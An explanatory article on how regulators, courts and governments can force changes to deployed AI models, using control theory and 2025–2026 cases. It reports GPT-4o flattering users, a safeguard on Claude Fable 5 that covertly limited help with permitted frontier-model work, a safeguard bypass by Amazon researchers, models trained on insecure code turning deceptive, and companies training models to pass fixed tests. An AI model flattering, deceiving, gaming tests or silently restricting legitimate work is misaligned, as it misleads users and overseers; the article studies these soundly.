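# Binding correction of deployed AI models by public institutions

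## What a deployed model consists of and who can change it

Binding correction of a deployed AI model is a change to a model already in use, or an end to its use, that a public body can legally require and enforce. Some faults are discovered only after release. On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI rewrote the chatbot's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

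OpenAI made both changes on its own initiative. A regulator that wanted the same result would have had to act through the company, because nobody outside it had access to the instructions or the model.

### The layers of a deployed service

A model is one part of the service built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act makes the same distinction, treating a model as a component that becomes a system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. Any of these parts can contain a fault or be changed to correct one.

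The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so a provider is unlikely to repeat it to fix one fault. Instead, providers train the existing model further, which is called post-training or fine-tuning. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year. A provider can also restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025. This is much faster, but it helps only if an earlier version without the fault exists.

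The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. Its author can edit it like any other text, and a change can take effect the same night. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted a comparison of ChatGPT's system prompt before and after a fix made on a Sunday night. The earlier version included the instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference".

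A model's instructions can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes dated system prompts for its consumer apps, and Willison (2026) found two for Claude Haiku 4.5, dated October 2025 and January 2026. Outsiders can read only some of the instructions, however. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, chats with web search turned on use other versions, which the company does not publish.

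Safety classifiers are smaller models that screen requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and the US government restricted the model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier against the technique within 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. The company's product range shows how much this layer matters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners at launch.

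The policy behind a safeguard can change faster than the classifier itself. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that limited its help with building frontier language models without notifying the user. Two days later, after an outcry, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). Because a safeguard can operate without notice, users may be unable to tell from the answers alone that a provider has changed it.

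Tools matter most for agents, which are models that plan and take steps towards a goal using tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's file system. Whoever builds the agent decides which tools it gets. Removing a tool is an ordinary software change that leaves the model's abilities intact but takes away a means of using them. The agent can then no longer do jobs that need that tool. Developers can go further by sandboxing the agent, which means confining it so that it cannot, for instance, post to the internet.

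Account controls determine who may use the service and how much. They take effect quickly but can be crude. The US order of June 12, 2026 concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The last layer is the hardware that runs the program. Whoever controls it can stop the program outright, whatever the state of the other layers.

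### Three ways of deploying

Control over these layers depends on how the model reaches its users. The AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-private purposes. Public authorities can be either. A hospital that uses a company's chatbot to draft letters is a deployer. A software firm that builds a product on someone else's model would be called a deployer of that model in everyday speech, but the Act may treat it as the provider of a new system.

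| Layer | Hosted by the provider | Served through a cloud company or another firm's product | Released as open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Provider, with the cloud company putting the new version into service | Anyone with a copy |
| System prompt | Provider | Mostly the firm that builds the product | Whoever runs the copy |
| Safety classifiers | Provider | Provider; the other firms can add their own | Whoever runs the copy, if they use any |
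| Agent tools | Provider, plus any that users connect | Mostly the firm that builds the product | Whoever runs the copy |
| Account controls | Provider | Shared between the firms | No central accounts |
| Machines | Provider | Cloud company | Whoever runs the copy |

A hosted model is the simplest case because the provider can change it once for every user, whether or not they want the change.

Changing a deployed model takes more steps when people also reach it through cloud companies and other firms' products. When the US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic restored the model on its own platforms the next day and promised access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". These other channels also affect which layer is worth changing. Many firms' software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), where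 Anthropic's updates to the system prompt in its own apps do not apply. A provider that cured a fault only by rewriting its own app's instructions would leave the fault in every product that relies on other instructions. A correction to the weights also reaches those products, provided that the firms behind them move to the new version.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies people have already made. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a developer that releases a model's weights gives up identity checks on users, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. The developer can still publish a repaired version, but the repair works only where downstream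 developers adopt it. The framework is somewhat credible as evidence because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops open models itself.

Openness also has advantages for oversight. Outside researchers, including regulators, can examine an open model directly instead of relying on its developer's account, and users can keep sensitive data on their own premises. The largest open models take substantial computing power and skill to run, so not everyone can run them. Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to its model GLM-5.3, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after safety evaluations. In a release like this, the developer can correct faults centrally only until it publishes the weights.

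### Why a learned model differs from ordinary software

When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer can usually find the faulty instruction, rewrite it and test the result. A model has no such instruction, because its behavior comes from patterns that nobody wrote. These patterns emerge during training, as an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections in a network each time the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples.

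In the GPT-4o episode, for example, OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model flatter users. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement. OpenAI's pre-release tests had generally looked good, partly because none measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

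A model can also give different answers to the same question, so a repair changes how often a fault occurs and seldom removes it. Results are typically reported as rates, such as the 99% figure for Anthropic's classifier. A public body that simply orders a behaviour to stop leaves open what failure rate would count as compliance and who picks the test cases.

Training meant to change a model's behavior in one setting can also change it in others. From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins, and the cause took months to find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers with and without the personality.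 By the time the company understood this, its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, so for its coding tool Codex the company used a written instruction to suppress the mentions instead. It also published a command that let users delete that instruction from their own computers. Users can therefore change a layer stored on their own machines even when the company hosts the model.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a more worrying case, a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. The researchers further trained models on examples where the response to a request contained insecure code that the request had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on matters unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as serving a harmless educational purpose. The flawed code alone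 therefore cannot explain the effect; its apparent purpose also matters. Later work has found the effect across model families and sizes, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that why such narrow training generalises so broadly is still an open question.

These experiments show that a narrow change to a model's weights can have broad effects. They used bad training data on purpose, so they do not show that a well-meant repair would do similar damage. Still, anyone who requires such a change has reason to ask for tests well outside the area of the original fault. The risk varies considerably between methods of altering a model.

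### From public body to user

Several kinds of public body can become involved. A regulator supervises an industry under a statute. For general-purpose models in the EU, this is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The rules it supervises became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A court decides cases that others bring. It can order a company to act, and it can set aside a regulator's order. Ministries and government departments act for the government of the day under powers that may have little to do with AI itself, such as export control.

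Testing institutes examine models and report what they find. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2026 its researchers tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. Other bodies can act on such evidence, but a test result alone doesn't require anyone to change anything.

These bodies do not normally change the model themselves. They send a decision to the provider, which changes one or more layers, and users then get a different service or none. On June 12, 2026, the US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and the company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Any cloud company or deployer between the provider and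 the user can delay the change. Once a model's weights are public, the correction may go no further than the provider, because users can run copies that the provider cannot change.

Law can apply at different points in the chain. The AI Act regulates both general-purpose models and systems, and the European Commission considers that these rules together cover agents, although the Act never mentions agents as a category. Other EU rules apply to the service. According to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), on August 31, 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to a list of digital services under closer legal scrutiny, the first chatbot on the list.

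People disagree about whether the model is the right place to intervene. Supporters point out that one change to a model can reduce misuse in every product built on it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute finds many of the objections compelling. It argues that constraints on models can hold back useful applications and do little against harms that arise from how people, organisations and software interact. For example, a long chatbot conversation can weaken a model's safety training in ways that a filter for forbidden content was not designed to catch. The objection to intervening at the model is strongest when the harm comes from one deployer's use, such as a hospital relying on a chatbot for decisions it handles badly. An order to the hospital would fix the problem without changing the service for everyone else. The objection is weaker for a fault like the flattery of April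 2025, which came from the model's training and which only OpenAI could remove.

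## What it means to have actuator power over a model

Actuator power is a public body's ability to change a deployed model's behaviour, even when the provider doesn't want to change it. In control engineering, the actuator is the part that acts on the system, such as the heater in a tank of water. A body can have more or less of this power, and can have it over one fault but not another. A regulator might be able to act within a week to stop a hosted chatbot from giving bad medical advice, yet be unable to stop the same advice from a model whose weights are public.

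For a correction to be binding, the public body needs both the legal right to demand the change and a working way of bringing it about. Legal power alone is not enough, because a provider can pay a court's fine and leave the model alone, and users then get the same answers as before. A regulator with only influence can ask for a change but can't count on getting it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update without any order, and it might well have done so at a regulator's request, but it would have been free to refuse.

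### The control loop

The Open University's *Systems concepts* describes control as a loop in which a system monitors some feature of a process and compares it with a set objective. If the value falls outside the permitted limits, the system sends a signal that alters an input to the process. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of a water bath that must stay between 36 and 37 °C. A thermometer is the sensor, the permitted range is the standard, and a thermostat controls the heater, which is the actuator.

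For a deployed model, the sensors include user complaints, incident reports and tests. The standard comes from a statute or a regulator's rules, and officials or judges make the decision. The actuator, however, is usually the provider's own engineers and computers. In that case, the regulator depends on the provider to carry out a correction, and the provider can block it.

A control loop can also be incomplete. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, a controller without the means to act only perceives the system, and one without perception exercises "blind control". CAISI only perceives when it tests a model's safeguards, because its findings bind nobody. A court exercises blind control if it orders a change and never learns whether it worked.

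The political scientist Christopher Hood brought this way of thinking into the study of government. *Tools of Government* (Hood, 1983) separates the tools with which a government acts on the world, called effectors, from those with which it gathers information, called detectors. Both draw on the same four resources: nodality, authority, treasure and organisation (Page and McLean, 2025, *Christopher Hood*). The blog ICTlogy (2007) recorded definitions of these from a lecture by Hood's co-author Helen Margetts: nodality is being at the centre of information networks, authority is the legal power to command or forbid, treasure is money, and organisation is a stock of people, buildings and equipment.

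A government can affect a model by publishing a warning, ordering a change, ending its purchase of the service, or altering a model that it runs itself. The last is the easiest because a ministry with a chatbot on its own servers can switch it off without going to court. When a private company runs the model, only the authority to order a change can produce a binding correction, though a warning or a lost contract may make the company more willing to make one.

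Later scholars made standard-setting a separate part of the scheme. In *Algorithmic regulation*, Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) follow the legal scholar Julia Black in treating regulation as three connected functions: setting standards, gathering information and intervening to change behaviour. Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken match these to "directors", "detectors" and "effectors" in *Algorithmic Regulation*, a collection by Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017).

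The scheme helps to explain why governments often set standards without adequate means of enforcing them, a problem that Colin Scott, in *Regulating the Public Sector*, says scholars of regulation had long observed. He adds that the three functions are often split among different bodies, such as a legislature, an agency and a court, which are unlikely to see the purpose of the rules in the same way. A correction can therefore fail even when each body has done its own job. Some American agencies combine all three functions, but they are exceptions.

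### Acting before release and after it

Engineers distinguish feedforward control, which follows a plan made in advance, from feedback control, which adjusts to how the system responds. *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) applies the distinction to AI. It compares feedforward control to dead reckoning, where the navigator must calculate the direction, size and timing of every move beforehand. Rules that a model must satisfy before release work in roughly this way. Feedback control resembles the way the US Food and Drug Administration monitors drugs on sale and issues a recall notice when it finds one unsafe.

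Varshney and colleagues favour feedback, alone or combined with feedforward, because people use models in ways their makers did not foresee. OpenAI's failure to catch GPT-4o's flattery in testing supports this view. But feedback starts only after a fault has appeared, and some harms are irreversible, so the need for correction after release does not justify skipping tests before it.

### How many responses a regulator needs

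A body that can only ban a model or leave it alone has few ways to respond to a fault. Ashby uses a game to explain why this matters. Player D chooses a row of the table below. Player R sees the choice and then chooses a column. R wins if the cell where the row and column meet contains the letter a.

| D's choice | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
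| 3 | c | b | a |

In this game, D stands for the disturbances that a system meets and R for the regulator. R can always win by answering disturbance 1 with response β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R could play only α, D's choice would determine the result. When each response gives a different outcome for every disturbance, a regulator with n responses to m disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below m/n. With twelve disturbances and three responses, for example, at least four outcomes remain.

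Ashby calls this the law of requisite variety. Measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses: V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R). To hold the outcome constant, the regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances. In his example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects differ in light and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings to make all the pictures come out alike.

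Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a regulator can manage with fewer responses than the law requires when something else absorbs part of the disturbance. A bacterium has only two responses, moving about more or moving about less, yet it copes with a complicated environment. A single response can also deal with many disturbances at once. Shutting a model down ends every fault it has, so an institution that only wants to stop harm may need no other power.

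If the body also wants people to keep the useful parts of the service, it needs more options, because a fault in an agent's tools calls for a different change from a fault in the model's training. The provider must also be able to make these finer changes. The June 2026 restriction on foreign nationals cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the provider lacked that ability.

### Six conditions for binding correction

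In a 1976 book, Hood described what "perfect administration" would require, including clear objectives, unambiguous instructions, perfect information and perfect compliance. As Page and McLean explain, he derived the list from the ways in which policies go wrong, and used it to diagnose failures. The control loop allows a similar list for models. Once a public body has found a fault, it needs:

1. an addressee within reach;
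2. legal authority;
3. a stated target;
4. a technical means that reaches the running copies;
5. verification;
6. a consequence for refusal.

Suppose a regulator finds that a homework chatbot recommends dangerous diets to teenagers. In each of the following cases only one condition is missing.

A regulator gives a company a lawful, precise order to fix a fault in its chatbot, and a single update would do this for everyone. But the company has no office, staff or money in the regulator's country, and its servers are abroad. It ignores the order because the regulator cannot collect a fine. The regulator might order local app stores to drop the chatbot, but this would cut off some users without changing the model.

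Now suppose the company is in the regulator's own city, but the regulator's statute covers only food supplements. The company goes to court, and the judge sets the order aside because the regulator has no legal authority over chatbots, however good its evidence about the diets may be.

A lawful order can still be too vague. If a regulator orders a company to make its chatbot "safe for young people", the company can add a warning under each answer and declare the work finished, and the regulator has no agreed measure to contradict it. A usable target specifies the behaviour, the test, the failure rate that counts as compliance and the deadline.

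Choosing that measure can be difficult. *The Rule-Execution Gap*, a self-published book chapter, gives the example of an order that a lending model must not discriminate. Statisticians define fairness in several ways, and when default rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot satisfy all of the definitions at once. If the order does not specify one, the company will choose. The EU has a similar problem on a larger scale. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how standards or further legislation must turn the AI Act's general duties into tests that an engineer can run. When the paper was written, the Commission had not yet adopted the sector-specific standards.

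In the next case the company has published the chatbot's weights, and thousands of schools run their own copies. The company obeys the order in full and releases a repaired version within a week. Copies at schools that never install the new version still behave as before, and a heavier fine for the company would not change that. The regulator could write to the schools if it knew which ones had a copy.

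A company can also fail in good faith. It installs a filter, tests it on its website and reports success without realising that its phone app sends requests by another route. A regulator that does not test the running service will close the case while teenagers with the app still receive the advice. *The Rule-Execution Gap* compares this to a cockpit where the pilot moves the controls and the instruments respond, but the flaps stay still. The regulator has to test many answers and assess them statistically, because one good answer proves little.

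Finally, the company may understand the order and still refuse. If the maximum fine equals an hour of the chatbot's revenue, paying it may be cheaper than fixing the model. Some companies follow official advice without any threat, but a regulator that depends on goodwill can achieve only the changes the company accepts.

### What delay and incomplete reach cost

Real corrections often meet these conditions late or only in part. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much harm can remain as a result.

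Let the chatbot cause r units of harm a day, for instance r dangerous answers, over a period of L days. T is the total delay in days before the remedy takes effect. It includes the time that the regulator needs to notice the fault and decide, and the time that the company needs to make and install the change. The remedy removes a share e of the harm wherever someone installs it, and it reaches a share q of the copies. Before day T the harm is rT. Afterwards the remedy removes a share eq of each day's harm, which leaves r(1 − eq) a day for the remaining L − T days. The total is:

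H = rT + r(1 − eq)(L − T)

With r = 1,000, L = 365 and e = 0.99, the results are as follows.

| Delay T (days) | Share of copies reached q | Total harm H |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 365,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 102,650 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 207,590 |
| 3 | 1 | 6,620 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 149,972 |

Cutting the delay from 100 days to 3 reduces the harm to about a fifteenth if the remedy reaches every copy, but only to a little under three quarters if it reaches 60% of copies. At 60% reach, even an instant remedy would leave 148,190 units of harm, more than one that reaches every copy after a 100-day delay. Delay is therefore the main concern for a hosted model, while reach may matter more for an open-weight model with many copies in use.

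The formula can also give the harm avoided, r × e × q × (L − T). Because these quantities are multiplied, even a perfect remedy avoids no harm if nobody installs it.

The calculation treats every copy as equally harmful, although the people most likely to misuse a model may be the least likely to update it. It assumes that the remedy works as well on the last day as on the first, although users may find ways around it or move to another model with the same fault. It also assumes that daily harm stays constant. Varshney and colleagues describe how harm can instead reinforce itself, in which case each week of delay does more damage than the last. If a biased model predicts that some workers will not earn promotion, those workers and their employer may invest less in training. Data from that workplace then seem to confirm the prediction, and the next version of the model learns from them.

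The most serious omission is the harm done by wrong corrections. Suppose the remedy removes 990 units of harm a day if the fault is real, but also blocks useful answers worth 500 units a day whether or not the regulator is right. A correction then does more good than harm on average only if the regulator has at least about a 51% chance of being right. If the finding is mistaken, acting sooner does more harm. If nobody reverses the correction, acting on day 3 destroys 181,000 units of benefit by the end of the year, while acting on day 100 destroys 132,500. Part of the delay in T may be time the regulator spends checking its evidence, and cutting that time can make mistakes more likely.

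### Where the comparison with a controller fails

Some critics doubt that control theory is much use for understanding public institutions. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applying the law to institutions and nations "more art than science". Ashby himself applied it to a nation, arguing that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted to the regulating power of one man, though he added that this would have to be tested in the future. Nobody can list in advance every fault that a language model might have, so a legislature cannot use the law to work out how many powers to grant. The law supports only the looser conclusion that a body with one crude response will handle many faults badly.

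Ashby assumes that the goal is settled before regulation begins: "we must know what is important and what is wanted". In politics, much of the argument is about what the goal should be. Ulbricht and Yeung report a criticism by Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede, who studied security programmes that screen air passengers and financial transfers. Defining regulation as the pursuit of a goal fixed in advance fits such programmes poorly, because their goals can be uncertain and change along the way.

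Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty is useful. Regulators, companies and auditors work out what a general duty means by applying it, and fixing the rules too early can cut this learning short. This is a good reason to leave some words in a statute open to interpretation. It is a weaker reason to leave a single order vague, because the company that receives the order has to know what will satisfy it.

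Unlike a water bath, regulated companies also react to the regulator. In the game above, R wins by moving second. If R must move first and D wants to avoid the letter a, D can win every time, because every column also contains b and c. A company facing a fixed, published test is in D's position, because it can train its model to pass the test without correcting the fault. Leighton Andrews, in the collection by Andrews and colleagues, notes that some companies have apparently built algorithms to deceive regulators, for example about emissions.

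Hood's idea of "contrived randomness" is a partial answer. Scott's examples are snap inspections in schools and prisons and the random reassignment of tax officials. A regulator can do something similar by choosing new test questions after the company has installed its remedy, so that the regulator again moves second.

The comparison is therefore most useful for finding missing parts. A correction that reaches no running copies will fail whether or not people agree about its goal, and delay does some harm even when the company cooperates. The comparison gives no reason to think the goal is good. Ashby shows that a perfect regulator gives whoever sets its target complete control over the outcome. A government that could quickly remove dangerous diet advice from every copy of a chatbot could remove criticism of itself the same way.

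## Recommendations, requests and orders

Public bodies use many instruments with AI providers, from published test results to orders backed by fines. Ranking these instruments by what happens if the provider does nothing is more reliable than ranking them by name, because some "requests" carry penalties while some statutory duties can be ignored without one.

| Instrument | What the public body does | If the provider does nothing |
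|---|---|---|
| Published finding | Tests a model and publishes the result | No legal effect; customers, journalists or another agency may react |
| Recommendation | Names a change that it thinks the provider should make | The provider may lawfully ignore it |
| Formal request | Asks a named provider for a specific step, usually by a date | No penalty, but the refusal is on record and an order may follow |
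| Voluntary commitment | Accepts the provider's public promise | The provider's reputation suffers; a consumer agency may act if the promise misled buyers |
| Commitment made legally binding | Turns the promise into a formal decision or settlement | The body can penalise the breach without proving the original fault |
| Order | Instructs the provider to make a change | A fine or another penalty |
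| Direct action by the state | Blocks the service or switches it off by its own means | The measure takes effect anyway |

Under the AI Act, the European Commission may "request" measures from a provider, but it can fine one that refuses, so the request is really an order.

In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that Windows users in Europe would see a screen offering a choice of web browsers, and the Commission made the promise binding under competition law. A later version of Windows left the screen out for about 15 million users over 14 months. Because the promise was binding, the Commission could fine Microsoft €561 million in 2013 for the breach alone, without having to prove that the company had abused its market power.

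Governments can also act directly, without the provider's cooperation. According to the Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Deployment*, Russia, Turkey and China block certain AI services entirely, partly to control what information people can access. Other governments keep tools such as the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek off official devices.

### Advisory bodies and laws in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute tests models and advises on them. It can tell a developer that a safeguard fails, but it cannot order the developer to fix it. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the institute as the national body for AI safety research, model evaluation and international coordination.

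MPs and peers have asked several times whether the AI Security Institute will get binding powers. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark said, when asked about statutory powers, that most AI systems should come under existing expert regulators at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). When a member of the Lords asked about binding functions that October, the government stressed the institute's research, according to the same source. In May 2026 an MP called the reliance on voluntary commitments insufficient. The minister replying again cited rules at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief, and added that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots within its scope. By September the government was refusing to back a bill against superintelligent AI while "exploring" narrower measures on national security,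 according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Regulating a model where it is used does little to correct faults that come from training, such as GPT-4o's flattery, because a hospital's regulator, for example, has no authority over the company that trained the model.

In the United States, CAISI had been renamed CAISSI by late October 2026, though its website still carries assessments under the old abbreviation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its functions, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, writing guidelines and evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It lists no power to issue orders. The functions also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, an unusual task for a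 body that assesses American companies' products.

The company Scale AI worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and tested about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models answered in most cases even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. A regulator might treat that as grounds for a correction, but CAISI has no power to order one. Scale's head of policy said it was up to the government to decide what to do.

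CAISI is also currently a weak adviser. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the time, the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will mute unwelcome findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Because nobody has to follow the centre's advice, it depends heavily on its reputation for candour, so the critics' worry seems more serious unless the centre starts publishing again.

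The US government has a separate testing scheme for the most capable models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026) directed officials to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order sets no penalty for developers that decline, and it states that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Tech Policy Press notes that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves American drugs.

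The administration completed the framework in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the White House announced no agreements. According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework leaves out open models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the text still unpublished on September 10, and the administration has not published it since. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them,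 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) argues that the order is voluntary in form but sets up lasting procedures, including the NSA's tests and the review period before release. These could help officials discover a fault, but the order concerns access before release and gives officials no new means of changing a model that people already use. It also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the order, the government used one of those powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

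On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a further accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and its text leaves open the possibility of writing the commitments into law later. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and by November 8 it had still not said how it would monitor the companies. The accord is therefore voluntary, and a company that hired no auditor would break its promise to the president but face no stated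 penalty.

Japan's AI Promotion Act puts the country's advisory approach into statute. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures, and Article 16 lets the government guide and advise those that do not. The government may also publish information about a case, but the Act has no penalties. A provider that breaks its legal duty to cooperate therefore faces only advice and publicity, which puts the duty somewhere between a recommendation and an order.

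The Act has political weight because the prime minister heads its AI headquarters, whose members include the whole cabinet, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the Act also provides for investigations when misuse of AI infringes people's rights. Guidelines issued under Japan's approach added no binding duties or fines in 2026, but Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) suggests that following them may protect company directors if someone later questions whether they did their jobs properly. Voluntary rules can gain some legal force this way, because a court needs a standard of reasonable conduct and may adopt an existing one.

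### How often organisations follow advice

AI testing institutes are too new, and publish too little, to have a useful record of compliance with their recommendations. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a longer one. It investigates accidents and recommends changes to agencies, companies and others, but cannot require them to comply. Since 1967 it has made more than 15,000 recommendations, and by its own count recipients have adopted over 80% of them. Its staff track each recommendation and judge whether the response is acceptable. The Secretary of Transportation must answer within 90 days and explain any refusal.

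The figure measures eventual adoption, which can take years. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing all 230 people aboard. Within months, the NTSB urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require changes that would keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks. The FAA did not issue its general rule on the subject until 2008.

Unlike the NTSB, the FAA can give binding orders. When it issues an airworthiness directive, nobody may lawfully fly an affected aircraft that does not comply. Orders to manufacturers can still leave some products in use uncorrected. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to recall a defective model, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that owners brought in only about two thirds of recalled vehicles for repair. The 80% adoption rate for NTSB recommendations does not show that advice works better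 than recalls, because it is a share of recommendations rather than of cars, and one adopted recommendation can affect a whole fleet or a single airport.

Meta's Oversight Board allows a closer comparison because it issues both binding rulings and advice to one company. Meta set up the board to review its decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta has promised to obey the board's ruling on each post unless that would break the law. It must respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations but may reject them. By the board's count, Meta has implemented or reported progress on about three quarters of more than 300 recommendations. Including "reported progress" makes this a generous measure, since a company can report progress for years without finishing the work.

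In a 2023 case, Meta's Oversight Board reviewed a Facebook video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened opponents with violence. The board issued a binding order to remove the video and a non-binding recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts. The case does not isolate the effect of the binding rule, because suspending a head of government also risks a conflict with a state. It does show that a company may decline the more consequential part of a decision when that part is optional. Even the binding order rests only on Meta's own commitment to comply, and no public authority fines Meta for disobeying the board.

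### Why a high acceptance rate can mislead

Advisers may choose to recommend what they expect the recipient to accept. Suppose an institute finds 100 faults in chatbots, of which 80 are cheap to fix and 20 are expensive. Companies fix 95% of the cheap faults it reports and 10% of the expensive ones. If the institute reports all 100, companies fix 78 and the acceptance rate is 78%. If it leaves out 15 of the expensive ones to avoid looking ineffective, the rate rises to 90%, but companies fix slightly fewer faults.

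The acceptance rate also counts every fault equally. If each fault that is expensive to fix in this example does ten times as much harm as a cheap one, an adviser that reports every fault has 78% of its advice accepted but removes only about 34% of the harm. An adviser's acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence of its effect unless the adviser also reports how serious the faults were and how much the changes cost.

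Even if it isn't timid, a testing institute that relies on companies for access has a reason to avoid advice that would make them withdraw it. Companies can also commit to things they already do. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories of the September accord were already taking some of its steps in some form, or had promised to. A monitor could later report excellent compliance with those parts even if the accord had changed nothing.

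Comparisons between advice and orders are biased against orders, because regulators tend to save orders for companies that have ignored advice and for changes that companies resist. Orders may then have a worse compliance record even if each one achieves more than advice would have in the same case.

### What advice does well and where it fails

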